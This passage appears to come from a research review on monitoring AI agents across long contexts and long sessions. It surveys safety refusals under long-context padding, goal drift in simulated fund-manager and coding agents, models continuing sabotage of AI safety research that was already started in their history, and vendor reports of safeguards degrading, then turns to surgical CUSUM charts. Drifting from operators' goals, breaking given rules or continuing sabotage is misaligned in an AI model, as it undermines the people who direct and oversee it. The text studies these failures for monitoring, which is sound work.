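Agents add another difficulty because a harmful task may take several steps, and the agent can fail at any of them. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding to tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark. Its tools simulate real ones, such as a search engine or a social media account, so the agent does no harm. Its public test set has 44 basic tasks in eight categories, including fraud and disinformation.

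Each task comes in four versions. The researchers used the easiest, which lists the steps and names the first tool to call, so that a failure would more likely reflect the padding than the difficulty of the task. They scored how much of each task the agent completed and used a language model to judge whether the agent had refused. They also ran benign tasks to see whether the agent could still do ordinary work.

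The padding was random tokens, fiction, factual text related to the task's category, or descriptions of other tasks. It came either before the task, like a history of past work, or after it, like extra material from the user. The table summarises the results for random tokens placed after the task.

| Model (context window) | Refusals of harmful tasks | Completion of harmful tasks | Completion of benign tasks |
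|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano (1 million) | Rose from about 5% to 40% | Fell to about a third | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast (2 million) | Fell from about 80% to 10% or 40% | Fell sharply after 50,000 tokens | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (128,000) | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the window's limit | Rose, then returned to about its starting level | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 (400,000) | Stayed very high | Low throughout, fell slightly | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested beyond |

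Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate at 200,000 tokens is about 10% in the paper's abstract, but in the results section it falls to half its initial 80%, which would be about 40%. Both figures show a decline, but an operator would need to repeat the test before using either as a baseline.

GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate did not follow a steady trend either. When the researchers extended the padding to 800,000 tokens, the model refused less often than at 200,000, while it kept getting worse at completing tasks. A curve fitted to the results up to 200,000 tokens would have predicted still more refusals at 800,000.

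GPT-4.1-nano's performance also varied with the type of padding. It completed the most harmful tasks with fiction, followed by related factual text, random tokens, and descriptions of other tasks. Grok 4 Fast did not show this order. For both models, performance declined more slowly when the padding came before the task, which kept the instructions close to the agent's first action. This fits Du and colleagues' finding that distance between related pieces of text can hurt performance.

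### Caution or breakdown

GPT-4.1-nano refused more often, but it also completed only half as much of the benign tasks, so the added refusals may not reflect greater caution. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of them. A model given too much context may respond that it cannot help because it can no longer follow the task.

A rough calculation suggests that refusals and breakdown both lowered the score on harmful tasks. As refusals rose from 5% to 40%, the share of harmful tasks the model attempted fell from 95% to 60%, which is 0.63 of its earlier level. The observed score fell further, to about a third of the original, so refusals alone would explain only part of the decline. If the model also completed half as much of the tasks it attempted, as it did on benign tasks, the score would fall to 0.63 × 0.5, or about 0.32 of the original,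 which is close to the observed result. The calculation does not show why the model refused, and the benign scores may include some refusals.

For Grok 4 Fast, the refusal rate gives the opposite impression. It fell from 80% to 10%, which would look like a collapse in safety, but the agent was also failing to complete harmful tasks, and by 200,000 tokens it could not complete benign ones either. Many harmful tasks had moved from "refused" to "attempted and failed" rather than to "completed". The failed attempts are still a concern, because a better model or a shorter context could turn them into successes. A monitor needs to record refusal and completion separately to tell failed attempts from completed tasks.

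When an agent refuses also matters. Hadeliya and colleagues call a refusal delayed if the agent has already used at least one tool. An agent might, for instance, search for harmful material and then refuse to post it. Delayed refusals were a small share of the total, but long contexts increased that share, especially for Grok 4 Fast. A monitor that records only how a session ended will count these sessions as safe even though the agent had already acted, so it should also record any actions before the refusal.

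### Limits of the padded tests

The study covers only four models, none of which is a Claude model. The easiest version of each task lets the agent skip most of the planning, so the researchers expect performance on harder tasks could decline sooner. Like Du and colleagues' filler, the padding differs from an agent's real history, which can put pressure on the agent in ways that neutral text does not.

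It is also unclear how much of the refusal behavior came from the models themselves. The researchers reached three of the models, including Grok 4 Fast, through OpenRouter, which serves models from many companies. In its own API, xAI adds a fixed safety prompt to Grok 4 Fast and uses filters that reject some harmful requests. If these safeguards were active in the tests, the results could partly reflect how a filter responds to long inputs, or a safety prompt that had less effect as the text after it got longer. The provider could then change how refusals vary with context length without changing the model.

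This is less of a problem for operators than for researchers, because operators usually need to measure the behaviour of the whole system, including any filters. But they need to know when a safeguard changes. Otherwise, they might mistake the effects of a new filter for a change in the model, or keep using a length curve that no longer applies.

### Estimating the direction of the effect

The refusal rate in live traffic is a poor substitute for these tests, because most requests to an ordinary product are harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the refusal rate for harmful requests rises from 5% to 40%. This adds only 0.035 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. If the refusal rate for harmless requests rises by one percentage point, the overall rate rises by almost as much. Changes in the overall rate would therefore mostly reflect how the agent handles harmless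 requests. The operator has to run test tasks at chosen context lengths to learn how length affects the agent's response to harmful requests.

Combining results from different models can hide the effect of length even in such a test. Suppose half the test tasks go to GPT-4.1-nano and half to Grok 4 Fast. With no padding, the combined refusal rate is 42.5%. At 200,000 tokens, using the higher of the two figures for Grok 4 Fast, it is 40%. The combined rate falls by only 2.5 points, although each model's refusal rate changes by at least 35 points.

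Even the direction of the length effect therefore has to be estimated separately for each model and outcome. A correction for more refusals in long sessions may suit GPT-4.1-nano, but it would be wrong for Grok 4 Fast, and also wrong for task completion in GPT-4.1-nano. The direction can also change with length, as it did for Llama-3.1-70B with essays, so tests have to cover more than the shortest and longest lengths.

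Detecting a change in refusals with context length takes more data than the published benchmarks provide. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in refusals from 80% to 70% with a standard 5% significance test, an operator would need about 290 independent tasks at each length. The version of AgentHarm that Hadeliya and colleagues used has 44. Running each task several times averages out random variation in the agent's answers, but it does not show how the agent would handle other harmful tasks.

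## Agents that drift from their goal over a long run

Unlike the padding in those tests, an agent's real history contains its own decisions and messages from people whose aims may differ from the operator's. Several studies have tested whether such a history causes goal drift, in which an agent moves away from its assigned goal. Drift often grows over a run, but the content of the history seems to matter more than its length.

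### A fund manager with two goals

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as managers of a simulated investment fund. At each step, which represented one quarter, the agent received a budget, news and growth forecasts, then bought or sold stocks. The system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) set the goal, such as minimising the portfolio's carbon emissions. High-growth stocks had high emissions, so the agent could not pursue profit and low emissions together.

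The pressure came from the agent's incoming messages. Investors complained by email about poor returns, articles described rivals doing better, and colleagues asked distracting technical questions. None of these messages contained an instruction to change its goal. Once the agent had acted against the goal, new articles praised the fund's change of direction, so an early lapse also changed what the agent read later.

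In a harder version, the system prompt told the agent to maximise profit until the fund reached $5 billion, then to minimise emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The researchers fixed the step at which the fund reached $5 billion, so the profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 steps regardless of what the agent did. The agent had to check the fund's size and notice for itself when to switch goals.

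The score for drift through action is based on the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its goal. It equals this share in a baseline run, with no pressure and no earlier phase, minus the share in the test run, or zero if the difference is negative. If the agent invests 80% of the budget in line with its goal in the baseline and 60% in the test, it scores 0.2. Drift through inaction compares the share of the portfolio still in the wrong stocks at the end between the two runs.

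Drift through action ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit, under pressure alone and with a prompt that only stated the goal. The more capable models drifted more on the profit goal, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both scored above 0.9. Adding a few sentences that called the stated goal the agent's only goal nearly eliminated the drift.

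In the switching task, drift grew as the profit phase got longer, even though the stronger prompt was used throughout. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for drift through action in all 240 runs, some of them longer than 100,000 tokens, though in the hardest condition it sometimes failed to sell old holdings. GPT-4o mini was the model most prone to drift but had the shortest history, using about 70,000 tokens for 64 steps, compared with 115,000 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

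For each model and phase length, all 20 test runs continued from the same profit-phase history, so they don't show how much the result would vary with a different history.

### Copying earlier behaviour

A longer profit phase adds tokens, stocks in the portfolio, and examples of the agent chasing profit. Arike and colleagues tried to separate these effects. When they replaced the whole phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, drift was much lower and barely rose with length, except for Haiku's failure to sell. When they instead kept the portfolio but emptied the context, drift did not grow significantly with the length of the phase, so a more complicated portfolio could not explain the growth in drift either.

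A follow-up experiment kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies, tool calls and tool results with nonsense. Drift rose with the number of nonsense replies, which suggests the agents were continuing the pattern of their earlier turns, much as models learn from the examples in a many-shot prompt.

The researchers call this evidence only suggestive. Each correlation with the original drift scores rests on five phase lengths, so it must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, and only one of the six they could calculate did. In addition, an agent that copies nonsense cannot call its tools, so it gets the maximum drift score without pursuing any rival goal.

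The researchers also swapped histories between models to test a different explanation, that some models drift less because they are better at reminding themselves of the goal and reasoning about it. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history, and Sonnet drifted through action for the first time when it continued GPT-4o mini's. These results gave the explanation only limited support, because most of the differences were not statistically significant and a large gap between the two models remained.

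Forgetting does not seem to be the main cause of drift. In one run, Haiku described both phases of its instructions accurately and then said it was choosing stocks purely for returns. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) reports a similar gap between recall and behaviour. Under pressure, Gemini Flash-Lite broke its constraints in 42.1% of runs at turn 1, 78.9% at turn 2 and 86.8% at turn 5, although it could still recall them after every turn. GPT-5.4's failure rate never exceeded 21.1%. Most of Flash-Lite's increase came between turns 1 and 2, so a straight line fitted to session length would describe it badly.

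### Newer models and inherited drift

Arike and colleagues warned that their simulation was too simple to test stronger models, and Menon, Saebo and colleagues confirmed this in a March 2026 follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift*. They gave the profit goal to GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without extended reasoning. None of these models drifted beyond minor fluctuations over 30 steps of pressure, although GPT-4o mini still did.

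The researchers then took a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and let each newer model continue it for ten steps, repeating the test ten times. Qwen3 and Gemini without reasoning moved further from the goal. Claude and Gemini with reasoning usually identified the right goal but pursued it poorly. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal.

In the switching task, GPT-4o mini completed the first phase and ten further steps before a newer model took over. GPT-5.1 and Gemini with reasoning consistently recovered within ten steps when the first phase lasted 16 steps, but only GPT-5.1 did when it lasted 32. The longer history also had twice as many steps on the old goal, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of context length.

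Some of this drift may come from caution about selling. The new model inherits a portfolio as well as a history, and Menon and colleagues scored how the whole portfolio was invested. Many models put new money into the right stocks but kept the old holdings. In one run of the ordinary switching task, Qwen3 reasoned that it had no explicit orders to sell. GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when the system prompt stated that the budget included previous investments.

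The effect also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, agents had a system prompt instruction to prioritize insured patients over uninsured ones. Of the models that took over from a GPT-4o mini run under pressure, only Qwen3 drifted notably. Drift here meant moving towards treating the sickest patients first, so a drift score measures departure from instructions rather than harm.

Another weakness of tests with a borrowed history is that the model may recognise that it didn't write the history. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into models' earlier turns and asked the models whether they had written it. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions that contradicted its preferences, with no false positives. It also often returned to its usual answer without identifying the insertion. Such tests could therefore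 understate how strongly a model follows a history it did write.

Menon and colleagues ran one test using models' own histories. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

An agent's history can also affect more serious behaviour. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) tested four Claude models as research agents at AI companies in 297 scenarios. None sabotaged the research unprompted. When the history already contained the start of a sabotage attempt, Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. The models could tell these scenarios from real use when asked,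 so the rates in deployment are uncertain. But the institute notes that one model could take over another's work wherever several models are in use.

### Coding agents and conflicting values

The other follow-up from March 2026, *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues), used more realistic work. GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 each received a rule in the system prompt and then 12 programming requests in random order. Each rule favoured one value over another, such as efficiency over security. In half of the conditions, the code contained comments against following the rule, ranging from a colleague's tip to a warning about legal consequences. The researchers also reversed each rule and ran every condition ten times.

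One rule told the agent to save time by not repeating a login check. When comments urged better security, GPT-5 mini's rate of deliberate violations, as scored by a language model judge, rose from 0% to 100% by the ninth request. There were only ten runs, so the 95% interval for the final rate extends down to about 72%. When the rule instead required the check and the comments urged speed, GPT-5 mini showed no comparable drift. The other two models rarely broke either version of the rule.

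The results for privacy were also uneven. When told to export user records without anonymising them, GPT-5 mini always complied if there were no comments and almost never did if comments urged privacy. Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards privacy. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from it. When told to anonymise the records, it sometimes exported them raw after reading comments that raw data was more useful.

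Saebo and colleagues identify three factors: conflict between the rule and a value the model seems to favour, pressure from the comments, and accumulated context. Accumulated context was the least consistent of the three, and it is hard to separate from pressure because each new request brought more hostile comments as well as more tokens.

An agent's compliance with two rules in the same session can also decline at different rates, depending on each rule's form and location. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tested compliance at six points between turns 5 and 25 and found that agents became less likely to obey prohibitions but kept following instructions to do something. In *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, compliance declined less over successive turns for rules in a repository's policy files than for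 rules in the user's messages.

### Changes in stated beliefs and actions

An agent may also change its position without a conflict over its goal. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after a long task. In some tasks, two models debated for ten rounds about moral dilemmas or whether to answer a possibly unsafe request. In others, models read long political texts or researched political topics on the web. The researchers recorded each model's stated position and its actions, such as which tool it chose when each option implied a position. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each changed.

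| Model | Debate: stated | Debate: actions | Reading: stated | Reading: actions | Research: stated | Research: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 | 9.5 | 23.6 |
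| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 10.8 |

In debates where one model presented facts to persuade the other, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 72.7% of cases. The debates used different questions from the reading and research tasks, so the table cannot show how much of the gap between them comes from persuasion.

The changes in action after reading and research are harder to interpret because some may be random. The main results include no control in which a model answers twice with nothing in between. Random variation would explain why GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini changed their actions about as often after research as after reading, even though research left far less source text in the context.

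The effect of length varied. In tests of persuasion over two to ten rounds, models' stated positions mostly changed early, while their actions kept changing as the conversation continued. When models read 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens, conservative texts generally shifted their answers more as length increased, while progressive texts changed answers early or not at all. The models initially leaned progressive, so they had more room to move the other way.

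The influential text would also be hard to detect automatically. When Geng and colleagues masked the 200 sentences most closely related to each question, Grok 4's answers still shifted in 90% of cases after it read conservative texts, the same rate as with the full text. A monitor that searched the context for passages on the relevant topic could miss whatever caused the change.

### Two sessions of 150,000 tokens

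In most of these experiments, a longer history also contained more of something else, such as past actions or attempts at persuasion. The error-injection experiments in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* most cleanly separate the effect of length from the effect of what the history contains. With an error-free history, the largest models tested without reasoning were still almost perfectly accurate at turn 100, so length alone had little effect on their accuracy. In ordinary use, their own errors would accumulate and make accuracy appear to fall with length.

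Let r(L, z) be the risk of failure in a session of length L whose history has content z. A curve fitted to length alone estimates an average:

R(L) = Σ P(z | L) · r(L, z), summed over the types of content z

P(z | L) is the share of sessions of length L that have content of type z. It depends partly on how people use the product, so R(L) can change even if the agent handles every type of session as before.

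Suppose, with invented numbers, that sessions of 150,000 tokens fail 2% of the time when the agent did all the earlier work and 20% of the time when it took over from an agent that had drifted. If 5% of these sessions are takeovers, the length curve gives an expected failure rate of 2.9%. If a new feature raised the share of takeovers to 25%, the actual rate would rise to 6.5%, and a length-adjusted chart could signal a decline in the agent's performance that had not happened. If takeovers instead stopped while the failure rate in ordinary sessions rose from 2% to 3%, the chart would miss the decline because the actual rate of 3.0% would be close to the expected 2.9%.

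The experiments support recording at least three covariates besides length. The best supported is earlier errors or violations in the session. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that each additional function an agent wrote was associated with 5.6% lower odds of following an instruction. Over ten functions, that would reduce compliance from 90% to about 83%, although the decline was uneven and seemed to depend on the task. Some agents missed the instruction early and then followed it in only 55.0% of later cases.

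A higher violation rate after an early violation does not prove that one violation caused the next, because the session may simply be difficult. Since violations are the agent's own behavior, a monitor that raised the expected rate after each one would also partly hide an increase in the agent's rule-breaking. Charting the first violation in each session separately from later ones would avoid this.

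Conflict between goals is harder to record. The operator can log which rule applied, whether it was a prohibition and where it appeared, but would need a classifier to detect text that argues against the rule. The evidence for this covariate comes mainly from small tests with contrived rules.

Inherited history is easier to handle, since the operator can log which model wrote each turn and whether the system prompt changed. This matters when the operator updates the model, because sessions still open have a history written by the old one. The log should also mark compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real coding sessions, the summaries dropped instructions on how to work and what to avoid six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Yet compaction barely changed benchmark scores for models with 1-million-token windows. A compacted session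 may therefore have a short context and a successful result even though the agent no longer has the user's prohibitions.

Splitting sessions by more covariates leaves fewer sessions in each group. The hypothetical operator in the first section had 100 long sessions a week in the reference period. Three yes-or-no covariates would split them into eight groups averaging 12 or 13 sessions each, too few for separate charts. A single statistical model that predicts each session's risk from all the covariates would use the data better.

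## Long conversations and growing sessions in deployed products

Most of the experiments so far used padding or histories that researchers had constructed. Microsoft and OpenAI have both reported that long conversations made their own chat products behave worse. Usage data show that the mix of session lengths in real products changes within months.

### Bing's five-turn limit

In February 2023, Microsoft launched the new Bing, which added a chat mode to its search engine. Microsoft (2023) says it runs on several technologies, including OpenAI's GPT-4. Users soon published strange conversations with the chatbot. *Bing Unbound* recounts one in which it declared its love for a New York Times reporter and told him that he did not love his wife.

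About a week and a half into the public trial, Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic with an empty context. Microsoft's reason, given in its announcement *The new Bing & Edge*, was that "very long chat sessions can confuse the underlying chat model". According to *Microsoft’s Bing AI Chatbot Is Now Limited To 50 Turns Per Day*, the company had said the trouble started at about 15 turns, three times the new limit.

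Five days later, Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, and it expected to raise them further, Search Engine Land reported. It also introduced a choice of tone, from "precise", with shorter answers, to "creative", with longer ones. The number of tokens in a six-turn session could therefore vary considerably with a user's settings.

Microsoft also reported that the vast majority of users found their answer within 5 turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, or roughly 25 turns. These long conversations make up more than 1% of all messages. If the other conversations averaged six messages (a hypothetical figure), the long ones would contain at least about 8% of the total.

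Microsoft did not publish failure rates by turn, so the size of the effect is unknown. But the limit changed the mix of session lengths, so even if the model stayed the same, the share of sessions with a strange answer should have fallen at first and risen again each time Microsoft raised the limit.

### OpenAI's warning about long interactions

OpenAI made a similar admission about safety in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), which says that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly refer a user to a suicide hotline at the first mention of intent, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI published the statement earlier than planned because of recent cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises.

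Some of the changes that followed affected the product around the model. ChatGPT already reminded users to take breaks during long sessions. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that some sensitive conversations would be sent to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system decides message by message and switches only temporarily. Several models can therefore write parts of one conversation. A monitor that attributes the whole conversation to the model the user selected would mix the models' results, most often in sensitive conversations.

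OpenAI also began to test long conversations directly, using a set of difficult ones based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail on them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that the latest models are over 95% reliable in longer conversations.

Pre-release tests that use long conversations can disagree with measurements of live traffic. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes OpenAI's pre-release tests for sensitive situations as typically very long conversations that already contain bad replies from past models. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.883 on the mental health test, down from 0.944 for the model it replaced, but early measurements of live traffic suggested a slight improvement, with low statistical confidence. Both results could be right, since a model can get worse at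 continuing long conversations that contain bad replies while getting better at the shorter conversations most users have.

Live measurements are also imprecise because the relevant conversations are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A sample of a million messages would have about 500 of these, and far fewer in any one band of conversation length.

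In May 2026, OpenAI reported further training on risks that become clear only over time. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% for self-harm and 16% for harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so the 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The same update introduced safety summaries, short notes about an earlier conversation that ChatGPT can use in a later one when it detects a serious risk. A new conversation may therefore contain few tokens even though its replies depend on a much longer history.

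The most detailed recent results come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for its August ChatGPT models. A simulated user holds an extended conversation that develops in response to the model's replies. The score is the share of replies that comply with policy. On self-harm, it rose from 0.816 for GPT-5.3 Instant to 0.967 for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, then fell to 0.901 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop was statistically significant, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses in its tests with real users and planned to investigate the difference.

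This drop looks smaller per reply than it would per conversation. If every reply in a 20-reply conversation carried the same independent risk, 51% of conversations would have no violations at a score of 0.967, and 12% would have none at 0.901. Violations probably cluster in certain conversations, so the real percentages would be higher. The score also pools early and late replies, so it cannot show whether the safeguards still weaken as a conversation grows.

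By September, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in severe cases where the danger emerges from the broader context.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a related problem in the company's agents, which were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. It also reports that training models to remember instructions kept a model aligned for longer, and it recommends that tests match the length of runs in real deployment. An operator who follows this advice has to keep measuring run lengths, because they change.

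### How much lengths have changed

The broadest public data come from *State of AI* (2026), which analyses billions of requests sent through OpenRouter. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy measured turns in Claude Code, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Mean prompt, OpenRouter | Early 2024 to late 2025 | About 1,500 to over 6,000 tokens |
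| Mean output, OpenRouter | Early 2024 to late 2025 | About 150 to 400 tokens |
| Mean prompt plus output, OpenRouter | Late 2023 to late 2025 | Under 2,000 to over 5,400 tokens |
| Median turn, Claude Code | Months to February 2026 | Stable at 40 to 55 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile turn, Claude Code | October 2025 to January 2026 | Under 25 to over 45 minutes |

The OpenRouter figures are slightly inconsistent, since the average length of prompt plus output is lower than the average for the prompt alone. The averages may cover slightly different periods. Either way, requests became roughly three to four times as long in about two years.

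This growth was uneven. Programming requests often exceeded 20,000 tokens, while prompts in all other categories were short and stayed about the same length. The average prompt in a general-purpose product could therefore grow because programmers had started using the product, even if nobody else changed their habits.

A mean is also a poor guide to a typical session. OpenRouter averages over requests, so long sessions get more weight, as they do in a per-action failure rate. The published figures include no percentiles, so we can't tell how much the longest requests raise the mean.

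In Anthropic's data, nearly every percentile of turn length below the 99th was stable, while the 99.9th almost doubled. The growth was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes to suggest that better models were not the only cause. From mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests that rapid growth in users changed the mix of turns, and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

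If context grows in only one turn out of a thousand, a chart of ordinary failures barely changes, because the overall rate would rise by at most 0.1 percentage points even if all of those turns failed. An increase of that size would be large for rare, serious events, such as those OpenAI's monitor flagged on 0.063% of GPT-6 Astra's tasks. Tasks and turns are different units, but the rate of events this rare could depend largely on the longest sessions, which the median context length doesn't reflect.

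Anthropic measured turns in time rather than tokens. Its fast mode generates text 2.5 times as quickly, so a 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating text would take 18 minutes in that mode.

Longer independent work can coincide with better results. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better models, a better product and more experienced users could all have contributed. Someone who fitted a curve to these sessions could conclude that independence improves performance, although added context mostly did not improve performance in the experiments with fixed tasks.

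Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), gives a better picture of ordinary sessions. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. Each prompt led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. The study excludes non-interactive use, which is a substantial share of activity and may have a different distribution of session lengths.

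The mix of work also changed during those seven months. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis together grew from about 10% to 20%. Anthropic does not report how this changed session length, but a monitor that compared April with October would be comparing different mixes of work.

### What an operator can see

Several changes can shift the mix of context lengths even when the model stays the same. The table lists their likely effects and the records that would reveal them.

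| Change | Likely effect on length | What the operator can log |
|---|---|---|
| Larger context window | Sessions continue past the old limit | The window size and the tokens in each request |
| Tool that returns long outputs | Context grows faster per action | The tool's name and the size of each result |
| Automatic summarising | Context drops mid-session, and the session may run longer | Each summary, or a sudden fall in input tokens |
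| New customers | Longer or shorter, depending on their work | The account and its start date, but not directly the user's skill or purpose |
| New prices | Cheaper tokens encourage longer prompts | The price plan and date, but not why usage changed |
| Turn limits or break reminders | Fewer long sessions | The date and setting of each change |

New customers can change the mix considerably. In Anthropic's later study, each prompt from a novice led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert. The difference in actions shrank to about 9% per step on a five-point expertise scale after the researchers controlled for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family. Much of the raw difference may come from what experts ask for. Anthropic needed a model to read the transcripts and estimate expertise, so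 an operator who keeps only token counts and account numbers would miss differences in expertise.

New open models on OpenRouter often gained substantial traffic within weeks. *State of AI* partly credits competitive pricing for the rapid growth of xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, and it excludes traffic from the model's free launch period from its ranking of reasoning models. If an operator sets a reference period during a free trial, the paying customers who follow may bring different work.

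Operators can collect many of the basic records without reading anyone's messages. OpenRouter's *State of AI* relies on metadata such as the time, model, provider and number of tokens in each prompt and output, which is enough to chart request length. Anthropic cannot reliably group its API requests into sessions, but an operator can do so by giving each session an identifier. From outside Anthropic, Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* measured turns using the activity logs that Claude Code exports, then grouped them into sessions.

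Operators also need to start recording before a change occurs. OpenRouter has category labels only from spring 2025, so its data cannot show how much programming contributed to the growth in prompt length before then. It did not record whether a request offered the model tools until September 2025, and the study left that measure out because the history was too short.

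## Heart surgery: scoring each outcome against its predicted risk

A hospital that tracks deaths after heart surgery has much the same problem as an operator who tracks failed sessions. Older and sicker patients die more often, so a surgeon's death rate depends partly on which patients the surgeon treats. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, proposed a risk-adjusted chart, which judges each outcome against the risk predicted for that patient. They were responding to a series of well-publicised cases in which high rates of surgical complications had gone unnoticed for too long.

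The data cover 6,994 operations at one UK heart surgery centre from 1992 to 1998. Within 30 days, 461 patients (6.6%) had died. The more experienced surgeons typically received the riskier patients. Nobody had formally monitored results during those years, so the researchers used 1992 and 1993 as a reference period and ran their charts on the rest as if monitoring had begun in 1994. The data set is now public, and the RDocumentation page for *vlad*, a statistical software package, uses the same split.

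Each patient had a Parsonnet score, a standard measure of risk that surgeons calculate before the operation. It combines factors such as age, sex, high blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function.

Adjusting a chart in this way had some precedent. According to Woodall's *The Use of Control Charts in Health-Care and Public-Health Surveillance*, Lie and colleagues appear to have been the first to do it with logistic regression, in 1993. They monitored cases of Down's syndrome and adjusted for the mother's age.

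### How a CUSUM adds up evidence

The surgical chart is a type of CUSUM, or cumulative sum chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial production. A chart of weekly rates judges each week separately. A CUSUM carries evidence forward from case to case, which makes it better at detecting small, lasting changes. It starts at zero, and its value after patient t is:

Xₜ = max(0, Xₜ₋₁ + Wₜ)

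Wₜ is the score for patient t, positive if the patient died and negative if the patient survived. The chart signals when X reaches a limit, h. Because X never falls below zero, a long run of good results cannot build up a reserve that hides later deaths.

The scores come from comparing an acceptable death rate, c₀, with a higher rate that the hospital wants to detect, c₁. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the patient's outcome at the higher rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate. For independent patients these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, and each patient's score is the logarithm of one ratio:

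- Death: log(c₁/c₀)
- Survival: log((1 − c₁)/(1 − c₀))

For example, at the centre's overall death rate of 6.6%, doubling the odds of death would raise the rate to 12.4%. A death then scores 0.63 and a survival −0.064, so about ten survivals cancel one death. With a limit of 4.5, eight deaths in a row would take the chart from zero to a signal. A longer period in which deaths were too frequent but not consecutive would also produce a signal.

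In 1986, George Moustakides proved that among all charts with the same average run length in control, a CUSUM with these log-likelihood scores has the shortest average run length after the change it was designed for. Woodall, Fogel and Steiner point out in *The Monitoring and Improvement of Surgical-Outcome Quality* (2015) that the proof assumes every case has the same risk. It therefore does not strictly cover a chart for patients with different risks.

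### Scores that depend on the patient

The simple CUSUM above gives every death the same score. Steiner and colleagues adjusted for risk by replacing the single rate c₀ with each patient's predicted probability of death, p.

The odds of death are p/(1 − p). Hospitals often want to detect a doubling of these odds. Doubling the probability itself would not work for the riskiest patients, because a risk of 60% would become 120%. If the odds double to 2p/(1 − p), the probability becomes:

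q = 2p/(1 − p + 2p) = 2p/(1 + p)

The probability of survival becomes 1 − q = (1 − p)/(1 + p). Dividing each new probability by the old one and taking logarithms gives the risk-adjusted scores:

- Death: log(q/p) = log(2/(1 + p))
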